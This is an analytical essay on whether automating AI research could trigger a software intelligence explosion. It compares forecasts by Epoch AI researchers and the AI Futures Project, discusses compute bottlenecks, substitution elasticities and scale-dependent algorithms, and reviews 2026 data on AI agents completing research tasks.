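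In this account, acceleration comes only after broad automation because it depends on the output of the whole economy. Automating a few thousand research jobs would not pay for a vast increase in chip production, but automating a large share of all work might. The essay therefore predicted several waves of job disruption before AI brought explosive growth or dramatic advances in medicine. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, most of the acceleration happens inside one company while the wider economy changes much less.

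Erdil used revenue to estimate how long broad automation would take. He calculated from American wages that the world's remote work might be worth about $20 trillion a year. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But it had recently been growing by about the same number of dollars each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. He preferred an intermediate projection, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

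Erdil used the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and reached $800 billion in 2000, but growth became about ten times slower after the dotcom crash. The comparison is a fair reason not to assume that fast growth will continue, but it doesn't show whether AI will speed up its own development, because internet companies in 2000 did not sell anything that could do their engineers' jobs. Erdil's forecast relies on his other arguments to rule out that feedback, and if they fail, past revenue is a poor guide to future growth.

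The figures for past growth may correctly show that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, but AI research could still be the first job that AI takes over completely. A company racing its rivals has reasons to automate its own research even if research is a small part of the economy. It can also start using a new AI at once, while a hospital or a bank might take years to reorganise around the same system. So if AI becomes able to do both kinds of work at the same time, research could still speed up before most other jobs change.

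### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be automated early because AI companies will aim for it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, to stay ahead of its competitors. Cotra made a similar point in her 2023 debate with Erdil. AI research is also well suited to training because an AI can write a program, run it on the company's own computers and get a result, often within hours, whereas someone learning to manage a business may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

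This reply is convincing for coding and for experiments with a clear score, but weaker for deciding what to investigate, because the value of a research direction may become clear only after months of expensive work. In the takeoff that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast, AI has to master this part of the job before the fastest stage can begin.

Kokotajlo described what the group expects in the meantime in a 2026 comment on Dean Ball's essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball had described the boldest forecast as superintelligence within months, or at most a couple of years, of automated AI research beginning "in earnest". Kokotajlo stressed that automated research had not yet begun in earnest. He estimated that AI was speeding up research and development by less than 50% overall, because the field was still in a "centaur" era, when AIs could do some parts of research but nowhere near all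 of it. He expected a dramatic acceleration around the time AI could do all of AI research, which he wrote was probably some years away but could conceivably happen later in 2026.

Under Amdahl's law, research would go only twice as fast even if AI did half of a researcher's work instantly. Most of the speedup would come when AI did nearly all the work.

Barnett and Erdil had cited the same effect as evidence for their own view. Researchers had automated much of their programming over the years, first with ready-made software libraries and then with AI, but the Epoch AI essay found only marginal benefits for the pace of science. Both groups therefore expected little acceleration from partial automation, so a modest speedup before full automation would be consistent with both views. They disagree about what happens when the last parts of AI research are automated, and whether AI will have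 taken over most other work by then.

Both groups expected partial automation to bring a modest speedup, a prediction that has not held up entirely. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If METR is right, a sizeable acceleration arrived while people were still doing much of the research.

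### Which research tasks agents completed in 2026

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. An agent here is an AI that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting its mistakes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the main results:

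| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% from August to mid-October |

The percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they are not shares of all research. OpenAI warned that the tasks its staff gave to agents may have changed between March and October. Some of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks were worth delegating.

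Even so, the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, while the rate on the shorter ones doubled. This matters to Erdil's argument, in which long, untidy work plays a large part in delaying automation. But even the longer tasks take at most eight hours, whereas a research project may take months and change direction several times.

The results by type of task don't fully support either side. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which sounds more like Erdil's agentic work than like a coding puzzle, because it means watching a process and noticing when something goes wrong. In *AI 2027*, AI masters programming before the rest of research, but the agents failed at three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, so OpenAI was clearly still some way from an automated coder. Such code often has to fit into a large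 existing system, which may be why agents found it difficult. If so, it is a good example of the mess Erdil had in mind.

In October 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI. During the same period, OpenAI's agents had trouble with serving code. The internal model and the agents may not have been the same system, but the pattern fits Moravec's paradox, since AI was doing original work in an abstract field while still failing at much routine engineering.

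Agents did even less of the planning. An earlier OpenAI report, covering January to August 2026, used a framework that Epoch AI had developed to sort agents' work into six phases of AI research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents did more in every phase over those months, but they still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months.

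There were also signs of change in the skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from inside one company.

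An independent test in July was less encouraging. METR (2026) looked at a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs that cost more than $10,000, AI agents made as much progress as between $0 and $3,000 of human labour would have. AI has advanced since then. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in the abilities that AI research requires, and growing difficulty in measuring them.

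Anthropic estimated how much of its research AI carried out, which is closer to what the two sides disagree about than a success rate on chosen tasks. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September the company's estimate that its AI, Claude, led 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The share rose very quickly, but work that people still supervise falls well short of the full automation that Kokotajlo was waiting for.

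None of these measurements compares AI research with other jobs. Testing Erdil's claim directly would require giving the same agents research tasks and other remote work of similar length and difficulty, and checking whether they did much better at the research. The evidence does show how much AI companies are willing to spend on automating their own work. EconoTimes reported that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents, the median respondent chose 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that companies will use AI for research early, whatever its share of the wider economy.

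OpenAI nevertheless said that humans were "still central to AI development", as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out a puzzle in OpenAI's charts. Researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July, and the amount of code each contributor changed had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Better-chosen experiments or code that added little could explain this. The same pattern would also appear if researchers had plenty of help with programming but not enough chips to run more experiments.

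## Whether a fixed supply of computing power would stop the acceleration

An AI company that automates its research gains many researchers, but it still has the same chips to test their ideas on. The Epoch researchers who doubt a software intelligence explosion mostly expect the shortage of chips to stop it. The outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the extra researchers can achieve without extra experiments.

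### When progress speeds up

In the simplest case, experiments use no computing power, so chips matter only for running the AI researchers. If the company makes its software twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many researchers, who do twice as much research each month. But each improvement takes more research than the last. The number r expresses this balance, as it did in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, though here it measures the returns to software R&D. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r.

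Each doubling of the total requires twice as much new research as the one before, but by then the AIs do research 2 to the power r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 to the power (1 − r) times as long as the last.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the tenth doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 0.04 times |
| 1 | the same | the same |
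| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 times |

At an r of 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. If the first doubling took six months, then under the formula infinitely many more would follow in the next 15 months. Real software would reach some physical limit first. At an r of 0.8, AI keeps improving itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration gradually stops.

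Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether research speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it goes at the start. A company whose research suddenly became 20 times faster would make a lot of progress in the first few months even if r were slightly below 1.

### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. The central estimates are above 1 in all three fields, but they are very uncertain, and much of the article explains why nobody should rely on such figures.

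Research effort is hard to measure. The estimate for language models uses the number of published papers on natural language processing, which leaves out useful work in other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which draw heavily on computer vision research. Adding every vision paper wouldn't solve the problem, because most had nothing to do with language.

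The results of research are also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had an average rate of software improvement but no reliable figures for each year, so they assumed steady progress. They thought the evidence for this assumption was weak, because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might have sped up progress.

They also tried measuring research effort at a single company, OpenAI. By their figures, its computing power grew about 3.7 times and its staff 2.3 times each year after November 2022, while software became about three times as efficient. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research, based on how much OpenAI spent on it compared with researchers. These figures put r at just under 1. But OpenAI also learned from academic research, which had probably been growing more slowly than its own. Including that work would lower the growth in research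 inputs for the same improvement in software, and so raise r.

The estimate also depends heavily on how fast software improves. In February 2026, Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that software was improving about tenfold a year, more than three times the earlier figure. Using the new figure in the OpenAI calculation would double r to about 2. Ho did not conclude that an explosion was likely, partly because larger training runs might account for much of the measured improvement.

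These figures all leave out the shortage of experiments. To include it, Ho and Whitfill used the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics in which a 1% increase in one input always raises output by a fixed percentage. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight and labour has the remaining third, a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would do only ten times as much useful research. This weighting cuts the effective r to a third of its value, which put all of their estimates below 1.

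Even the r of 2 would fall to about 0.67. With these growth rates and weights, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for the effective r to exceed 1. Ho's 80% range for software progress ran from twofold to 50-fold a year, so it doesn't rule out an explosion.

### The ceiling on research speed

Cobb-Douglas is a fairly mild version of the objection because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips. Erdil and his colleagues suspected that research labour and compute are instead complements, so that more of one achieves little without more of the other. If so, no number of AI researchers could push progress past a certain speed with a fixed supply of compute.

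Ho and Whitfill credit Erdil and Barnett with raising this problem. Tom Davidson, who belongs to neither camp, worked out what it would mean in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson used a constant-elasticity production function, a formula that economists use to describe how well one input can replace another:

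Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour replaces compute. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when ρ is zero, and the inputs are complements when ρ is below zero.

Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and drops out of the sum, so progress can never go faster than α^(1/ρ). Davidson gave both inputs equal weight. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the two-thirds weight on compute that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending.

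| ρ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with two-thirds of the weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace | 1.5 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 8 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 0 | none | none |

The Epoch researchers had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so they used the value of about −0.4 implied by Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing. They concluded that a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell how they had arrived at "tenfold", but in his reconstruction of the argument, progress could reach at most about six times today's pace, before accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

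A ceiling of six would rule out most of *AI 2027*, whose progress multipliers rise from 5 to 2,000. Even a ceiling of 32 would allow only the first two of its four multipliers. With equal weights, ρ would have to be above about −0.09 for a multiplier of 2,000 to be possible.

Davidson considered the weights less important than ρ and didn't vary them. The table suggests that they matter a good deal, since raising the weight on computing power from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 8. Spending is an imperfect guide to the right weight, because spending shares match the weights only in competitive markets, and the market for AI chips is far from competitive. Still, a forecaster who accepts Ho and Whitfill's estimate should expect a much lower ceiling than Davidson's equal weights imply.

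Davidson gave several reasons to doubt that ρ is as low in AI research as in factories. In the data behind most estimates of ρ, the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. The data also show the effect of adding workers to a factory, but not of making workers far more intelligent or 50 times faster at thinking, which could matter more in research than on a production line. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish the right figure for AI research.

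Davidson goes further with an argument from long-run growth. Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones suggested that this is because people eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A company with millions of AI researchers might do the same, perhaps within days or weeks because the AIs think so fast. That is possible, but the company would have to find out which new ways of working were effective. If that took large experiments, the supply of chips would limit the reorganisation too.

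Davidson also found the low ceilings implausible in themselves. With unlimited brilliant labour, a company could design much better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. After talking to AI researchers about such possibilities, Davidson thought a maximum below ten times today's pace was implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Manufacturing offers few comparable savings. There may also be several routes to better AI, and a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration only if it blocked all of them.

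The value of ρ is close to the centre of the disagreement with Erdil, who defines a software-only singularity as requiring a tenfold speedup. With equal weights, that is possible only if ρ is above −0.3. Erdil's comparison with factories implies a lower value and Davidson's intuitions about AI research suggest a higher one, but neither researcher has measured it.

Davidson's best guess for ρ was between −0.2 and 0. He thought the exact value within that range would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner than that. With a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives about 32 times today's pace if ρ is 0 and about 10 times if ρ is −0.2. A threefold difference at that stage could mean a takeoff takes three years instead of one.

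### What counts as an experiment

More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same hardware. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on AIs of that ability. Davidson thought this completely undermined the objection, because the useful amount of experimental compute would grow along with the number of AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut, which assumes that amount stays constant, would then be too large.

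The objection still holds if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The experiments must then grow along with those runs, and better algorithms don't let a company run more of them. There is some evidence for this. Ho cited Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Ho also doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning training on a model as weak as 2019's GPT-2, even if they had thought of it. Josephson reported in an Epoch guest post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most computing power to find and validate.

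Davidson replied that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power over the previous decade, so the number of these large experiments the world could run had fallen a lot. If they were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it had not. This is good evidence against an absolute limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of AI researchers was also growing quickly and might have made up for having fewer large experiments.

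Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method uses the sharp fall in the price of computing power relative to researchers' wages over the period. If chips can easily replace people, a company should buy so many more chips that their share of its spending rises. If it needs the two together, it should spend a growing share on people, who have become relatively expensive. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

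The companies had bought far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes and implies no ceiling.

They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each experiment was getting more expensive relative to wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. The companies were therefore spending a growing share on large experiments as their relative price rose, as they would if experiments and labour were complements. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would add nothing to progress.

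Whitfill and Wu found that if σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether returns to research are high enough, much as in the simple calculation with r. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

The −0.10 estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They then calculated the number of large experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so that number is constant in their data by assumption. They acknowledged that this could make the estimate badly wrong. In effect,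 the calculation measures only changes in the number of employees.

The estimate of 2.58 uses the same ratio but better data. Whitfill and Wu noted that if the simpler model were correct, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed its result. The change is weaker evidence against the simpler model than it would normally be, because they had calculated research compute from training compute. Neither estimate is reliable enough to decide between Davidson and the Epoch researchers.

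Ho and Whitfill concluded later in 2025 that statistics of this kind had yielded most of what they could, and that the debate needed experiments. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they found. If people with a tenth of the chips did nearly as well, a fixed supply would be a weak constraint. Another experiment would test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and others would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which few organisations can pay for.

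The question was still open in the autumn of 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published in September, listed experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks and cited both of Whitfill's papers. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) modelled when AI labour can replace human labour but left the effect of compute bottlenecks to future research.

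### Getting more from each experiment

The AI Futures Project's forecasts already allow for scarce experiments, and rely on better research taste to get more out of each one. In Davidson's formula, if a brilliant researcher is equivalent to many ordinary ones, greater ability raises L but does not change the ceiling. If better taste instead makes each experiment ten times as informative, the effect is the same as having ten times as much experimental compute, so the ceiling rises tenfold, for example from 6 to 60. The AI Futures Project treats taste in this second way.

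This addresses the objection, but it makes the forecast depend on how far research taste can improve. An excellent researcher can avoid pointless experiments and learn more from good ones. At some point, though, the remaining uncertainty may be about facts that only a large training run can reveal. The group's analogy with other skills doesn't show that this point is far away.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives some idea of what would happen without such taste. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. The author concluded that existing trends would probably lead to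 extremely powerful AI even without full automation of coding or superhuman taste. But the model assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing, so it isn't evidence that an explosion could happen with a fixed supply.

### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, approached the question by imagining a company with plenty of chips and hardly any time. He was the main author, with Lifland, of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project that compares this company with two others. All three have the same total computing power, measured in years of work by one H100 chip.

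| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

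NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it has automated its research. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 AIs think 50 times faster than people, so one calendar year gives them 50 years of working time. They have the same chips as before, so they can do only one-fiftieth as much computing in each year of working time.

Greenblatt and Lifland expected most readers to think that SlowCorp would do badly. They guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in about a tenth of its year or less. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, and the ratio between their workforces is ten times as large. They therefore expected AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess was about 20 times. They argued that anyone who thinks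 losing labour would cripple a company but a similar gain would barely help should explain why today's companies happen to sit at the point where the effect changes.

Complementary inputs explain why it is consistent to expect SlowCorp to fail and AutomatedCorp to disappoint. Greenblatt and Lifland gave the example of a wheat farm, which grows much less with a hundredth of its usual water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Davidson's formula shows the same asymmetry. If labour is measured only by the number of workers and their speed, SlowCorp has 1/250 as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. With ρ at −0.4, SlowCorp's research is about 57 times slower than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is only about five times faster.

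Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that AI companies are at such a special point. They noted that the computing power available for research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any input becoming useless. They also imagined aliens who were 50 times slower than people and had only median researchers. To the aliens, a company like NormalCorp would look like AutomatedCorp, and they might doubt its speed for the same reasons that people doubt AutomatedCorp's. Without direct evidence about where the limits lie, humans have no better reason than the aliens to think they have reached them.

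The argument is useful because it makes people apply the same standard to losses and gains. But companies choose their mix of people and chips in response to prices, and a company that spends sensibly will tend to stop adding either input when the other becomes the better purchase. This gives some reason to expect that NormalCorp is near the point where the benefits of extra labour alone start to fade. Greenblatt and Lifland replied that no company can buy much faster or much better employees at any price, so spending patterns are weak evidence of what such employees would be worth.

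They conceded other differences. A week may be especially bad for human work because people need time to get started. They tried to compensate for the effort that large teams waste by making SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. And a few outstanding researchers may matter more than the average, so losing them could hurt SlowCorp more than gaining thousands of them would help AutomatedCorp.

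In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader calculated that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher and no time for a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. AI development has adapted to its present mix of people and chips, so a company suddenly given a very different mix would fail partly because its methods no longer fitted. If the whole field had grown up with SlowCorp's constraints, it would have automated more of its routine testing and learned to train models in a day. The reader expected such a field to be slower than today's, but could not guess by how much. This considerably weakens the thought experiment, which depends on SlowCorp's failure seeming obvious.

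Another participant returned to large experiments, arguing that computing power had grown ten-million-fold but the number of experiments near the size of the largest models had not, so the historical comparison might miss the real bottleneck. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. If it limited its training runs to about 10^25 operations, it could run many experiments near that scale. It would use about 1,000 times less training compute, which, according to the reply, is equivalent to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. A company that improved its algorithms 20 times faster would recover that in a few months. But this works only if small models can support the necessary discoveries, and the original objection was that they can't.

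A third participant suspected that researchers acquire research taste mostly by running experiments. If so, the AI Futures Project's answer to the shortage of experiments is weaker, because better taste would require computing power. AIs could still learn from records of past experiments, or pool what thousands of copies had seen, so the shortage might slow improvement in taste without stopping it.

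Large numbers of AIs may also duplicate each other's work and be hard to coordinate. One reader wrote that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that deciding what each should work on would get harder as their number grew. The reader therefore preferred a speedup of 10 to Greenblatt's 20. Trammell (2026) developed a related objection for Epoch in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A firm that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds little, because an idea needs to be discovered only once. This limit would apply even if chips were plentiful.

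Ho and Whitfill pointed out that the simple calculation with r allows unlimited progress almost at once if a company adds enough researchers. In practice, some discoveries have to come after others, and even an infinite number of researchers would have to wait for an experiment to finish. Greenblatt and Lifland's AutomatedCorp avoids the most extreme version of this mistake because much of its advantage comes from thinking faster, which helps with work that has to happen in sequence.

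### The argument over "a major bottleneck"

By 2026 the two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of bottleneck. In the February essay, Ho wrote that a forecast of the explosion depends on the returns to software R&D and on whether compute would be "a major bottleneck". Ho guessed that compute bottlenecks would be strong, and so leaned against a drastic acceleration.

In the comments on Epoch AI's newsletter, a reader objected that the question should be about training compute. The reader wrote that experimental compute would obviously be a major bottleneck, and that both *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model were built on that assumption. Ho admitted that the wording was vague and said it was meant to cover both kinds of compute. Ho suggested asking, more precisely, how likely software efficiency was to improve by more than five orders of magnitude in under a year.

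The reader wasn't satisfied, because that question was about whether takeoff will be fast and didn't identify a reason why it might or might not be. Ho agreed, and explained that calling compute a bottleneck settles little without knowing how much the shortage of each kind of compute lowers the chance of an explosion. Ho therefore proposed asking "to what extent" compute would be a bottleneck.

The change of wording matters because a strong bottleneck is compatible with very fast progress. Improving by five orders of magnitude in one year would compress five years of progress at Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, or more than ten years at the older estimate of threefold. A ceiling of two or three times today's pace would rule this out on either estimate, while a ceiling of 32 times would allow it on both, provided that the AIs got close enough to the ceiling before ideas became too hard to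 find.

Ho gave about a 15% chance of an improvement that large in a year if AI research were automated. Davidson had used almost the same definition in 2025 and put the chance at 10–40%, though he doubted whether he really disagreed with Epoch.

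## Whether better software depends on larger training runs

A better algorithm may not help much until a company uses it to train a bigger model. Such an algorithm is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute, the computing power used to train one model. Scale-dependence limits how much an improvement helps even after a company has run enough experiments to find it, while a shortage of experiments slows the search itself. If most important improvements depend on scale, a company with a fixed supply of chips might soon have little software progress left to make, however good its AI researchers are.

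*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two formulas for capability. Forecasters usually assume the first, A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Under this formula, doubling A raises capability as much as doubling T, at any scale. In the second, a deliberately extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only while T is greater than A. Automated researchers could then invent a far better algorithm and gain nothing from it until their company had more training compute. Real innovations probably fall between these cases.

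### How fast software improves

Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, measures software progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given capability. If a new method cuts that requirement to a third, software has become three times as efficient. A company can then use as much compute as before to get a model that would have needed three times as much with the old method. Ho counts better data as software too, and so considers the usual term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

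Researchers infer this rate from models that companies have already released. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a capability score. But companies often keep the training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy too quickly to show long-run trends.

One method tracks the fall in the training compute that models use to reach a given level of capability. Each trend line rests on only a few models, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, compute efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold a year.

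The other method fits a statistical model to many AIs at once, so its estimate depends on the model's assumptions. A 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false. Whitfill argued that it could have made the paper's estimate of the rate of software progress up to nine times too high.

The error bars on the estimates Ho collected range from about 1.1× to 300× per year. The table shows the main results of two papers Ho co-wrote, a paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and an analysis by Aaron Scher, followed by Ho's own guess.

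| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's guess covers all of training, including post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. The other estimates mostly miss these stages because companies publish so little about them. Ho had little confidence in any exact number but thought "several times a year" was well supported, because different methods agree on it and individual cases fit. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which works out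 to an improvement of two to five times a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that a software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient is poorly known, and in the paper it is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

### Where the gains came from

If software efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this hard to believe, since the two models don't look that different as algorithms. Scale-dependence could explain such a large gain if researchers made only a few big improvements, which became more valuable each year because companies kept training larger models.

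The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. They mainly compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it began to replace in 2017. They also undid several later improvements to a modern Transformer to see whether those, too, mattered more at larger scales.

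The training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10^17. Ho reported that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The later improvements gave a modest gain that hardly changed with scale. They also overlapped, and although multiplying the separate gains of all the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested gives a factor of 21.7, a model that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

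The same trends, extended to 10^23 operations, imply a total gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of this gain comes from the Transformer and from "Chinchilla" scaling, a better way of dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. A revised version of the paper put the total at 3,360 times by 2023 and attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

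If this is right, part of what looks like a stream of discoveries is the same discovery applied at larger and larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues illustrated this with mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. They assumed this design always doubles efficiency. If a company trained a larger model of this kind each year and changed nothing else, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

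The extrapolation is the weak part because it goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest Transformer in the experiments and more than six beyond the largest LSTM. From 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 operations, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. At that pace, it would reach roughly 14,000-fold at 10^23 operations. If the true slope were a quarter lower, it would reach only about 2,800-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that their results were sensitive to the slope and that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach told Ho that the project had been short of computing power, which is why the models were so small.

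The experiments also did not test post-training or better data. Even taken at face value, 2.23 times a year is far below Ho's estimate of 10, so if Ho is right, something else must account for much of the progress.

Other research suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues thought. They treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with higher estimates, one of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

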